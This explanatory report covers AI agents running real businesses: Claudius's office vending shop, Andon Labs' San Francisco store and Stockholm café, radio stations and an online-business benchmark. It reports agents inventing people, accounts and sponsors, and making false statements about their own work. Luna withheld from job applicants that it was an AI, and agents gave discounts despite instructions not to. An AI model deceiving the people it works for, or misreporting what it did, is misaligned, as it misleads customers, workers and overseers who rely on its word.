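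Deciding how much cash to tie up in stock was harder. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that an agent running one of Andon Labs' real machines had tried to buy five items at about $500 each. The order failed because the agent had only around $1,600, so it bought three, the most it could afford, and had about $100 left for everything else. The agent should have realized from the failed order that the purchase was too big for the business. Backlund thought at the time that models had no notion of saving money to use later.

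### Quoting a price before knowing the cost

Claudius raised a price in response to demand only once, when it raised Sumo Citrus, a type of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero even though staff could get the same drink free from a refrigerator beside the shop, and it kept that price after a customer pointed this out.

The shop lost the most money on metal cubes. When an employee asked for a price, Claudius quoted one without checking what the supplier charged. The employee accepted, and Claudius then bought the cube for more than it had quoted. This kind of error tends to grow because a price below cost attracts buyers, and the shop's losses rose as the cubes became more popular.

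Anthropic has not published what Claudius paid or charged for a tungsten cube, so the loss on each one is unknown. Anthropic does report that the shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Lewis-Kraus, probably describing the same event, writes that cheap sales of the cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April. Anthropic's chart of the shop's net value starts at about $1,000, so the loss was very roughly $170. That is a small sum, but the shop would have had to increase its remaining value by about 20% to recover.

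The cubes should have been among the shop's best products. Customers wanted them as a novelty and could not get them from the free refrigerator, so Claudius could probably have charged well above cost. It only needed to look up the cost first, and it had a working web search.

### Discounts and lessons that did not last

Employees also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it then let other customers use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

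The shop also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. One of them asked whether this made sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic employees. By that estimate, the discount applied to nearly everything the shop sold. An item that cost the shop $1.50 and was listed at $2.00 would sell for $1.50 and earn nothing.

Claudius replied that this was an excellent point. After more discussion it announced that it would simplify its prices and abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering the codes again. Anthropic names learning and memory as serious weaknesses of this version, so the decision may have dropped out of the context window. Claudius may also have remembered the decision but given in to whoever wrote to it last.

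The shop lost money over the month. Anthropic concluded that, if it were going into the vending business, it would not hire Claudius.

### An invented account and an invented person

Some of Claudius's errors had little to do with business sense. According to Anthropic, it gave customers an invented account, supposedly on the payment app Venmo. Lewis-Kraus writes instead that Claudius itself paid money into the account. Anthropic's version is more likely, because even in phase two the agent had no means of making payments. Neither version includes the amount of money involved.

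On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another company to do the restocking. It also complained about an Andon Labs employee's unprofessional tone and claimed to have phoned the company's main office. Backlund, who had been answering its formal messages with very short ones, told it there was no main office. Overnight, Claudius wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

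The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a parcel. Claudius then tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. Eventually it noticed that it was April 1. Its notes describe a meeting with security that never happened, where it learned that someone had altered it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to running the shop. Petersson recalls that the episode lasted more than 36 hours, slightly longer than Anthropic's dates allow.

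Anthropic does not know what triggered this or how the agent recovered. It notes that the setup was somewhat deceptive, since Claudius was told to use email but its messages went through Slack, but it does not offer this as the cause. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the trouble started in the argument with Backlund and spread to Claudius's simultaneous conversations with customers. This fits how an agent works, because once its history contains a claim to have signed a contract in person, the model writes its next message as a continuation of that claim.

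Petersson, who stresses that he is no expert, also suggests that the notes of the imaginary meeting cancelled out the earlier text. If so, Claudius recovered the same way it had gone wrong, by writing something false and then treating it as true. Backlund remembers a smaller example of the same pattern, in which Claudius mentioned a friend it had met at a conference on international snacks. When employees asked it to invite the friend to speak, it answered that they had only chatted briefly.

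### What changed in phase two

In December 2025 Anthropic published the results of a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 ran the shop until Sonnet 4.5 took over. Anthropic did not train either model specially for shopkeeping, but it rewrote the instructions and added tools to address particular failures from phase one.

| Task | What Claudius had in phase two | Intended or reported effect |
|---|---|---|
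| Quoting a price | An instruction to research the price and delivery time before answering | Higher prices and longer waits, both more realistic |
| Avoiding sales at a loss | The purchase cost of every item, always visible in the stock system | Fewer items priced below cost |
| Collecting money | Payment links, so that customers could pay before Claudius ordered | Less risk of a customer not paying |
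| Remembering customers and orders | A customer database and a tool for setting reminders | Better tracking of customers, suppliers and deliveries |
| Comparing suppliers | A web browser and deeper online research | Better information for its quotes |

Anthropic counts the compulsory procedure for new requests among its most effective changes. In phase one, Claudius would answer immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The procedure required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy in a human company, where a checklist preserves what earlier employees learned from their mistakes. The comparison fits Claudius, whose own lessons lasted only a few days. It no longer had to remember what happened with the cubes, because the instruction to check came with every new request.

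Anthropic also gave a second agent, Clothius, the job of designing and ordering T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. Its most popular custom product was a stress ball. Many of its products made a reasonable profit, but it sold hats with the shop's name on them very cheaply, and Anthropic could not work out why. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Anthropic was less pleased with Seymour Cash, the agent it made Claudius's manager.

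Only the founders describe another change. Backlund told Latent Space that in phase one a single agent had to jump between perhaps ten Slack conversations, each about a different order. In phase two, Andon Labs ran several branches of the agent in parallel, one per conversation. The branches shared some memory so that customers still seemed to be dealing with one shopkeeper.

### How well the shop did

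The business, which Claudius had named Vendings and Stuff, added a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. As phase two went on, its money-losing weeks largely disappeared. Clothius made a profit on some kinds of tungsten cube. Making a profit on them became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself, so better pricing was not the only reason the cubes stopped losing money.

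The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reported that new models and tools had "finally made the AI profitable". Anthropic is more cautious, admitting that when the shop expanded abroad, it could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. Anthropic's chart of weekly profits also combines all locations, so a good week in San Francisco could hide a bad one in London.

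The sums were small. In one message Seymour Cash reported $408.75 of sales in a day and $2,649.20 so far that quarter, against a target of $15,000. The remaining gap given in the same message is off by about $64, so these figures need checking.

### Poor tools or poor judgement

Anthropic gives two explanations for the failures. One is that Claudius lacked the right tools and instructions. The other is that its training to be helpful made it too eager to please, so that it ran the shop like "a friend who just wants to be nice". An owner can fix the tools and instructions with better software, but if the model's judgement was at fault, the owner may have to wait for a better model or have a person supervise it.

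Eagerness to please explains the discounts and the free cubes well, and probably the low quotes. It does not explain why Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a $15 six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Accepting would have pleased the customer and earned the shop up to $85. It also does not explain why Claudius invented a Venmo account, since that helped nobody.

Poor tools were only part of the problem. Even without a new stock system, Claudius could have searched the web for the cost of a tungsten cube, but no rule required it to.

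Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) shows how much it can help to ask an agent to check its plans. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 started a "Happy Hour" in which everything, including special orders, cost $1, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. When someone asked whether the offer was financially sound, the agent estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders. The model could evidently do the calculation, but it had made the offer first. Andon Labs found more generally that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether a plan was feasible helped keep it on track.

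The same report suggests that a newer model alone was not enough. Sonnet 4 was also the first model Anthropic used in phase two. By August 2025, Andon Labs' agents had made more than $14,000 in sales, but none had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. The agents still gave discounts when explicitly instructed not to.

Anthropic's compulsory procedure was also an instruction in the prompt, so it is unclear why a model would follow it but ignore the ban on discounts. The reason may be that customers who want a discount keep arguing against the ban, whereas hardly anyone objects when a shopkeeper looks up a price. If so, procedures will be better at preventing errors made in haste than errors that customers push for.

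It is impossible to tell from phase two how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the scaffold, because Anthropic replaced the model twice while it was also adding tools and rewriting instructions. It says there was no clean break between the phases. Anthropic also says that its employees, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have improved any shopkeeper's results.

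Separating the effect of the model from that of the tools and procedures would require running Sonnet 3.7 with those of phase two, and Sonnet 4.5 with only those of phase one. Anthropic reports no such trial. It let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try the setups from both phases, but those setups differed in model, tools and procedures all at once.

Simulations can vary the model or the scaffold while holding the other fixed, and they suggest that both matter. Andon Labs gives every model on Vending-Bench 2 the same simple scaffold, yet when GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of $15,515, the model in fifth place had only $9,047. In MerchantBench, a richer scaffold greatly helped one model and slightly hurt another, so a tool that helps one agent may not help others. Neither simulation, however, includes office colleagues who ask the agent for special prices.

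Later models seem to have better judgement. Backlund told Latent Space in June 2026 that Claudius, by then running on the latest Sonnet model, was less likely to quote prices that were too low, and so had less need of a strict manager. Petersson thinks newer training methods have made models behave less like assistants. Their impressions are useful because they watch the agents every day, but the scaffold had also changed, so the newer models may not account for all of the improvement.

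In Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), Petersson says that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that he doubts people could do much better. No person has run the office shop for comparison, so that doubt rests on his own estimate of how a human shopkeeper would do.

The same article describes a trial in which Andon Labs had an agent named Vendo buy supplies for a Fortune conference, taking requests from about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson explained that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once, a problem the parallel branches in phase two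 were supposed to solve.

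## Running premises and employing people

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a store and a café run by AI agents. Luna runs Andon Market, in the Cow Hollow district of San Francisco, and Mona runs Andon Café in Stockholm. Both agents had to manage people as well as stock, which Claudius never did. A store or café has to schedule its staff, open on time, and pay rent whether or not customers come, whereas an office refrigerator can be left unattended all night.

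### What Luna chose to sell

Andon Labs told Luna to turn a profit and let it decide what kind of shop to open. Luna chose a gift shop. It designed the brand, found painters and contractors, commissioned a mural, and set the prices and opening hours. Stan reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept in touch with the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras.

Andon Market's website names Luna as owner and describes a carefully chosen range of prints, books, games and candles. Visitors found the shop less coherent. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes empty front windows, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and many candles. Luna had put its smiley-face logo on mugs and T-shirts, but some were printed so badly that only a circle was visible. Luna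 also stocked tungsten cubes, according to Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*.

Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a reprint from Bloomberg, criticizes Luna for buying too many kinds of scented candle. The candles became the standing joke about the shop, but they were a poor choice of range that a human shopkeeper could also make, and may not reflect a memory problem. Andon Labs' founders thought Luna was fairly good at managing inventory. Its handling of toilet-seat covers looks more like a memory problem. Luna ordered 1,000 of them for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, evidently because it still had a record that the shop owned them but not of why it had bought them.

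The founders, rather than Luna, created one obstacle to sales by leaving off price tags so that customers would have to talk to the agent. To learn a price, a customer picks up a telephone receiver attached to an iPad and tells Luna what they are holding. A mug cost $28, a bar of soap $10 and a handful of pistachios $14.

### Closed days and mounting losses

De Boer says in *An AI Bot Is Actually Running a Retail Store in San Francisco* that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the shop's second day. Later in April, it decided on a whim not to staff a busy weekend as planned, but reversed the decision after talking to the employees. By the time of the New York Times article, its scheduling mistakes had kept the shop closed for three days in a row.

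The shop had lost about $13,000 by then. Much of that was probably the cost of opening, since the shop had been open for less than two weeks, and rent and wages for that time would come to perhaps $6,000 with one person on duty. Luna told the local television station that it could make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

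According to Luna, the shop needed to take in around $500 a day to break even, but that looks too low. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $250 a day. The website lists 56 opening hours a week, an average of eight a day, and Luna paid its staff $22 to $24 an hour, so having one person in the shop costs about $184 a day. Rent and wages together come to roughly $434, which leaves $66 of the $500 to pay for the goods. If the goods cost half their retail price, the shop would need to take in about $870 a day, or sell 31 mugs. Luna's figure makes sense only if it meant $500 of profit on the goods, or if it left out the rent.

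Reports of the shop's later losses conflict. NBC Palm Springs (2026) put them at roughly $62,000 in early August. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash*, which draws on TIME magazine's reporting, gives a remaining balance of $61,186 after five months, a loss of $38,814 from $100,000. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026) similarly puts the loss at almost $40,000. NBC Palm Springs may have confused the money left with the money lost.

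Even $38,814 may understate the cost of the experiment. Bloomberg treats the lease as a commitment by Andon Labs, separate from Luna's budget. If Andon Labs pays the rent itself, five months of it would add $37,500 and nearly double the loss. But some of the money went on stock that was still on the shelves.

The shop does not seem to have done better in the autumn. A reporter from the local news site SFGATE visited in September and found no customers, nothing useful for sale and a shop losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter may have come on a quiet afternoon, but the shop's balance also suggests that it had few customers.

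On 2 December, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED published a podcast episode about the shop, *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*. An accompanying photograph shows the iPad on the counter, which names Claude Fable 5.2 as the model behind Luna and displays an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21. If this is the bank balance, the shop had used up another $35,000 since August, faster than before, and at that rate would run out of money in about three months. If it is total sales, the shop had taken in a little over $100 a day since April, far below even Luna's target.

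The result can't fairly be attributed to the model alone. Andon Labs chose the street and the rent before Luna had any say, and nobody knows whether a human manager could have made a gift shop profitable there. Luna's website advertises the shop's appearance on the front page of The New York Times, and some early customers presumably came to see the AI rather than to shop. Such publicity can help sales in the first month, but a shop that depends on curiosity can expect to be doing badly by the sixth, whoever runs it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, doubts that the store has any clear purpose except as marketing for Andon Labs.

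### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs repeated the experiment in Sweden partly to see how an agent would handle European bureaucracy, according to *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, a summary of Lukas Petersson's own post. The agent, Mona, started with about $21,000 and handled permits, utilities and accounts with wholesalers well.

Mona was much worse at shopping. It bought 120 eggs, and when the baristas pointed out that they had no stove to cook them on, it suggested the high-speed oven. They had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Willison also quotes Andon Labs as saying that fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that call for fresh ones. The baristas began displaying such purchases in view of the customers, on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

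Forgetting cannot explain the mistake with the tomatoes, so a larger context window would not have prevented it. Mona knew that the tomatoes were spoiling and found a product that would not spoil. But it overlooked what the tomatoes were for, which it could have learned by asking a barista.

### How a forgotten order leads to another

The 3,000 rubber gloves are a more plausible case of forgetting. As a made-up example, suppose the scaffold keeps the last four days of messages and gloves come in boxes of 500.

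On Monday Mona reads in the hygiene rules that a café needs gloves, and orders a box. If gloves come up again on Wednesday, the model's context window still includes the order, which shows that they are on the way.

Meanwhile each day adds bread orders, invoices and messages from the baristas, and by the following Monday Mona's glove order has dropped out of the model's context window. The model cannot see the box in the storeroom, and the baristas have no reason to mention gloves while they have plenty. When the hygiene rules come up again, the context contains a rule that requires gloves but no record that anyone has bought any, so the model orders another box.

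Each of these orders is sensible given the text the model has, but the model can't detect the repetition because its input never includes two of the orders at once. After six rounds the café owns 3,000 gloves, and only the people who have to store them know how many there are.

The usual fix is for the scaffold to insert a stock list into the prompt whenever the agent is about to buy something. This works only if someone records each box as it arrives.

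An owner can check the supplier's invoices to see whether the agent forgot its earlier orders. Six orders for 500 gloves, each placed after the previous one had dropped out of the agent's context window, would suggest that it did. A single order for 3,000 would mean that the agent misjudged how many gloves a small café needs, perhaps because wholesalers sell them in large cases. Reports of the gloves date from the café's first weeks, so the agent had time to forget and reorder repeatedly only if its context window was short. A single oversized order therefore remains quite possible, and would need a different remedy, such as a limit on quantities.

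### Two accounts of the same café

Petersson told Fortune that the café passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities, which are among the strictest in Europe. He considers this one of the most striking moments of the experiment.

The unfavourable account comes mostly from an Associated Press report in early May. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, which relays that report, the café had by then made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. PC Gamer, drawing on the same report, says Mona also messaged the baristas outside working hours.

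The two accounts do not contradict each other. A labour inspection checks whether an employer meets its legal duties, and a café can meet them all and still run out of bread. It is also unclear how much credit Mona deserves, because Andon Labs is the baristas' legal employer. The inspection is good evidence that the arrangement as a whole was acceptable under Swedish rules, but weak evidence that an agent could have managed it alone.

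OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, does little to settle the matter because it is inconsistent. Its summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, mentions concerns about labour rights and employees' well-being but says no direct harm has occurred. The explanation below it describes violations of labour rights as having already happened. The passed inspection is more consistent with the summary.

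The café's finances may also be better than they look. It spent more than $16,000 in a few weeks, but some of that went on one-time set-up costs, including a supply of napkins that will last for years. Sales were $5,700, so if set-up costs came to about $10,300, the café was already covering its everyday expenses. If they came to only $5,000, it had lost more than $5,000 on three weeks of ordinary trading.

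That calculation assumes the café kept its takings separate from its budget. If the $5,700 went into the same account, the café had spent nearly $22,000 in all, and it was breaking even only if about $16,000 of that went on set-up costs. Anyone judging a new business run by an agent needs separate figures for set-up and running costs, and needs updated figures after a few months, when the set-up costs no longer obscure the rest.

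### Agents on the radio

Andon Labs also put agents in charge of four radio stations. A station has no perishable stock or shop staff to manage, but its agent still needs income. The problems included invented sponsors. An invented sponsor is worse for a business than Claudius's invented colleague, because an owner who believes in the sponsor will count on money that never arrives.

The agent at one station objected to its own working conditions. A model trained on human writing about overwork can produce such a complaint without suffering, so the objection on its own is poor evidence about the model's welfare. It is still a practical problem, because a station needs an agent that keeps broadcasting.

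### Hiring and pay

Luna wrote the job advertisements for Andon Market, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. According to *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, daily.dev's summary of Andon Labs' launch post, Luna withheld this when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring.

Luna deliberately withheld from applicants that they would be working for an AI, because the shop could not open without staff and some applicants would drop out if they knew. But the information matters most to those applicants. Someone who would refuse to work for an AI could sit through an interview, and perhaps turn down another job, before finding out.

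By late April Luna had three employees. It paid Felix Johnson, an experienced retail worker, $24 an hour and the other two, both women, $22. None of them received health benefits. SFist reported the pay difference in *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). When The New York Times asked about it, Luna replied that Johnson had more experience.

Johnson gave Bloomberg another explanation, which was that Luna had first offered him $21 and he had bargained it up to $24. Both explanations may be true, since experienced workers often bargain harder. But if bargaining made the difference, Luna's answer left out the main cause. Three workers are far too few to show that the agent treats women differently, but their case illustrates how an agent that gives in to pressure, as Claudius did with discounts, could end up paying people unequally without intending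 to. An owner could prevent this with a fixed pay scale.

### Cameras and false statements

Luna monitors its employees through the shop's security cameras, according to Tom Ryan of RetailWire, who cites the founders' post. Many shops have cameras, and Luna has a legitimate use for them because it cannot otherwise see whether the door is open. But software can check the footage all day at little cost, which a human manager is too busy to do.

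In practice, Luna seems to have made little use of this power. One employee was late for most shifts over several months, and the agent rarely did anything about it. Luna could have used the cameras to supervise closely, but it didn't.

OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists two complaints besides the monitoring: Luna lied about what it had done in the store, and system errors led it to try to hire someone in Afghanistan. This summary is AI-generated too, and the false statements may have been errors rather than lies. Either way, after a few false statements, employees will reasonably stop relying on what the manager writes.

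### The first dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired one of its employees. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, presented the case as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. Algorithms had dismissed workers before, for example in delivery, but this was apparently the first time a language model had made such a decision, although how far Luna made it is open to question.

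Luna wrote an employee handbook before hiring began. According to Alex Goryachev, its attendance rule said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a written warning, and further ones could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. The employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. With only six on-time shifts, the employee's third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift, so a manager who remembered the rule would probably have sent a warning within the first weeks.

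Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. One late arrival delayed the shop's opening by 68 minutes. LobsterBlog counts 27 times that Luna told a late employee "no worries", which suggests that colleagues also came late and got the same answer.

Barmann writes that the employee asked to go out for snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. On another day, Luna replied "STOP" when the employee, who was alone in the shop, announced a trip to a store.

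Eventually a member of Andon Labs' staff stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after the staff member told it about earlier warnings, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

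The reports disagree about whether Luna had given those earlier warnings. Stan writes that Luna had given progressive warnings and arranged extra training over several months. Goryachev writes that it let every late arrival pass without a warning. Perhaps Luna sent friendly reminders that one writer counts as warnings and the other does not. If Luna never gave a written warning, its first answer was the one its handbook required, and the staff member's remark led it to choose a harsher step instead.

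The case is poor evidence that AI managers will be quick to fire people. Without the intervention, Luna would probably have kept the employee. Petersson thinks that a human boss would have acted much sooner, and that the experiment did not show that an AI would be more ruthless. But he worries about later models, because developers increasingly train them to pursue goals ruthlessly.

A more immediate danger is that an agent follows the lead of whoever questions it. A company that wants to dismiss someone could ask its agent pointed questions, get the recommendation it wanted, and present the result as a machine's impartial decision. There is no sign that Andon Labs intended this, and it disclosed that Luna had needed a nudge, which a less candid employer might not do.

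After deciding to dismiss an employee for lateness, Luna followed a proper procedure. It called for the employee to be told in conversation, which required a human, and it informed the other staff. It was hastier about finding a replacement. The candidate it recommended was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview, which was a bad sign given why the previous employee was dismissed.

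### What the workers say

The employees who have spoken to reporters are not afraid of Luna. Johnson told The New York Times in April that Luna checked in often and wrote in a kind tone, though he found its choice of stock "very all over the place". He told Bloomberg that, with Luna's approval, he had started letting local artists hang their paintings in the shop. NBC Palm Springs reports that Luna approved every request for time off.

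An employee's account in August was less warm. He had worked part-time at the shop from the start, and told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him, because he had found the former colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more concerned that Luna was not running the store profitably.

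Others dislike the idea more than the job. InternetUA, citing TIME, quotes a worker it calls Felix Carson, possibly a garbling of Johnson's name. He says that the work makes him feel sick but he needs it, and that being able to do something doesn't mean one should. Johnson had earlier complained that San Francisco had sold out to the technology industry, and laughed at his own double standard in taking the job.

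These accounts come from a few people in one small shop, who spoke to journalists while still employed there. Their pay is also guaranteed, which removes much of what makes a bad manager frightening. When Luna cancels a shift without notice, Andon Labs' staff work out how to pay for it. Workers who needed those shifts to pay their rent might describe Luna less kindly.

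## Starting a business and finding its first customers

Luna and Mona had premises on city streets, so a few customers would have found them whatever the agents did. A new online business has no passers-by, so its owner has to reach strangers through advertising, messages or search engines. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Andon Labs had three models start five online businesses each. All 15 lost money, and the model that lost the least sold nothing.

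### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each business opened on 30 November 2026 with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours. Andon Labs published the results on 5 December. It supplied the accounts, but each agent had to think of an idea, build a website, set a price and find customers without human help.

Other rules limited what the agents could sell and how. They could not send unsolicited sales messages, which were the cheapest way to reach strangers and which agents in Bottleneck Labs' August trial had abused. They also had to offer more than a chatbot could, such as a finished document or a printed product. The 24-hour delivery rule excluded most goods from distant suppliers. Refunds had to be easy, so a customer could still reverse a sale later.

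That left advertising as the obvious way to find customers. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, where advertisers typically pay for each click on their link. The losses in the table below come from Andon Labs' list of the 15 businesses, and the money spent is the loss plus the revenue.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Money spent | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $89 |
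| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $1,282 | $256 |

These figures leave out the inference cost, so the true losses were larger.

Fable spent the most and earned back 41 cents of every dollar, while Neon earned back 9 cents. Neon would have made about nine sales instead of one if its spending had brought in customers at Fable's rate. Four of Fable's five businesses sold something, so its lead did not depend on one lucky product.

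### What sold and what did not

Fable's Rescheck Desk sold energy-code permit reports to builders. In much of the United States, builders have to show that a planned house meets an energy code before they can get a permit. REScheck is a free government program for checking this, and the business evidently offered to do the paperwork. The business made four sales for a total of $316, an average of $79 each.

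This was a shrewd choice of product because customers know exactly what they need, are likely to search for it by name, and would lose far more than $79 if a house were delayed. Builders also need a completed report, which a chatbot's explanation of the energy code can't replace. Even so, Rescheck Desk spent $450, or about $112 for each $79 sale, and lost $134. Two more orders would have covered its costs if they had been cheap to fulfil.

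Same Day Funeral Programs, another of Fable's businesses, sold the booklets that mourners receive at a service. Families have only a few days to arrange the service, so quick delivery is worth paying for. The business made two sales totaling $338, more revenue than any of the other 14, but it had the largest loss, $503. It spent about $420 to get each $169 order. Printers and funeral homes presumably advertise to the same families, which would make each click expensive, but Fable may also have chosen its search terms badly.

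Santa Picked Up made as many sales as Rescheck Desk but earned far less. It and a translation business that made one sale took in only about $44 combined, so the average Santa order brought in less than $11. The name suggests that the business sold phone calls from Santa. If so, Fable had entered a market where prices were already under pressure. *AI is coming for Santa's job* (Rosalsky, 2026) describes a woman who built a business on live calls with Santa and now has to compete with cheaper AI. Santa Picked Up spent roughly $50 per order and would have needed at least five times as many customers from the same spending to break even. A better website was unlikely to bring in that many, but a higher price might have helped.

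Astra's Gathered Portrait sold nothing and lost $254, more than half of the model's total loss. Astra's other four businesses lost an average of $48, and one of them, Exhibit Volume, lost $18. Judged by profit alone, Exhibit Volume was the best of the 15 businesses and Same Day Funeral Programs was the worst, although only the funeral business had any customers.

### How close the advertising came to paying

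Fable's conversion rate, the share of clicks that ended in a purchase, was 1.7%. Faisal compares this with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

If 1.7% of clicks led to a sale, eleven sales took about 650 clicks. Fable spent $1,711 across its five businesses, so each click cost at most about $2.64. The actual cost was probably a little lower, because some of the money went on other things. Astra, for example, spent $65 per business on advertising but lost $89, leaving $24 for everything else.

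At those prices, Fable spent about $156 for each sale, and the average sale brought in $63. If 4% of the same visitors had bought something, Fable would have made about 26 sales, worth about $1,640 in total. The total loss would have shrunk from $1,013 to about $70, or $14 per business.

This assumes that the clicks would have cost the same, that the additional customers would have bought the same mix of products, and that no one would have asked for a refund. It also assumes that the 15 extra orders would have cost nothing to fulfil, which is nearly true of a report sent by email but not of printed booklets. If each had cost $10, the loss would have been about $220 instead of $70.

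The total also hides large differences between the businesses. The next table applies the same improvement to each business by multiplying its revenue by 4 and dividing the result by 1.7. The table treats the Santa and translation businesses as one because only their combined revenue can be worked out.

| Fable's businesses | Money spent | Actual result | Result at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
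| Rescheck Desk | $450 | −$134 | +$294 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | $841 | −$503 | −$46 |
| Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow | $325 | −$281 | −$222 |
| Tacky & Bright | $95 | −$95 | −$95 |
| Total | $1,711 | −$1,013 | −$69 |

A better conversion rate would have made one of the five businesses, Rescheck Desk, clearly profitable and left the other four at a loss, in some cases a large one. An owner should then close the weak businesses and move their money to Rescheck Desk. That only works if enough builders are searching for its reports, and four sales are too few to tell.

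Chance probably does not explain the whole gap between 1.7% and 4%, because with 11 sales from about 650 clicks, the underlying rate is plausibly between 0.9% and 3%. But 4% may be too high a standard for a business in its first week. An established shop has reviews, returning customers and advertisements refined over months, whereas Fable's customers had to trust a website that had existed for a day or two. No person started a business under the same rules, so Fable may have done about as well as a competent human beginner.

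A low conversion rate can also have several causes, each with a different remedy. The advertisement may attract people who want something else, the website may look untrustworthy, or the price may be too high. The owner can narrow down the causes by checking where visitors leave. If most leave within seconds, the advertisement is the more likely cause, but if they reach the payment page and then stop, the cause is more likely to be the price or a lack of trust.

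### Why the model that sold nothing came first

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit. Every business lost money, so an agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all 15. Astra came closest to leaving its money untouched. Andon Labs says Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy."

Astra's calculation turned out to be correct. Together the 15 businesses spent about $3,570 and took in $826, or 23 cents for each dollar spent. But Astra had not learned this from experience, and 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a short report on the results, adds that its conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data.

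Astra advertised too little to supply that data. It spent about $325 on ads across all five businesses, enough to buy roughly 120 clicks at Fable's prices. At Fable's conversion rate, that many clicks would produce two sales on average, and none about one time in eight. Astra's lack of sales is therefore weak evidence that its products were worse than Fable's. Astra also turned away some of the customers it found.

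The trial lasted only 77 hours, which made caution more attractive than it would be for a real owner. Suppose an agent can spend $200 on advertising to test a product, with a one-in-five chance of finding one that earns $20 a day. If two days remain after the test, the expected earnings are one fifth of $40, or $8, far less than the test costs. If a year remains, they are about $1,450, and the agent should run the test. An agent that sensibly refused to spend in this trial could therefore spend freely in a longer one.

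That is a partial defence of Astra, but the score is little evidence of its ability to run a business, since an owner can leave money in the bank without an agent's help. Ranking by profit will become more useful once some model reliably earns one, because an idle agent will no longer come first. Until then, the number of sales and the cost of winning each one are more informative, and Fable did best by those measures.

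This result was hard to predict from the simulated vending machine. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model in this trial, did far better than Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench 2. One likely reason is that the simulation supplies the demand. Simulated customers will buy drinks at a reasonable price, so the agent mainly has to buy stock at low prices and keep the machine full. In Make Me a Million-Bench, the agent had to find out whether anyone wanted the product at all. Fable may also have been bolder than in the simulation because it was less inclined to think it was being tested, though nobody has checked this.

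### Terms of service, birth dates and promises

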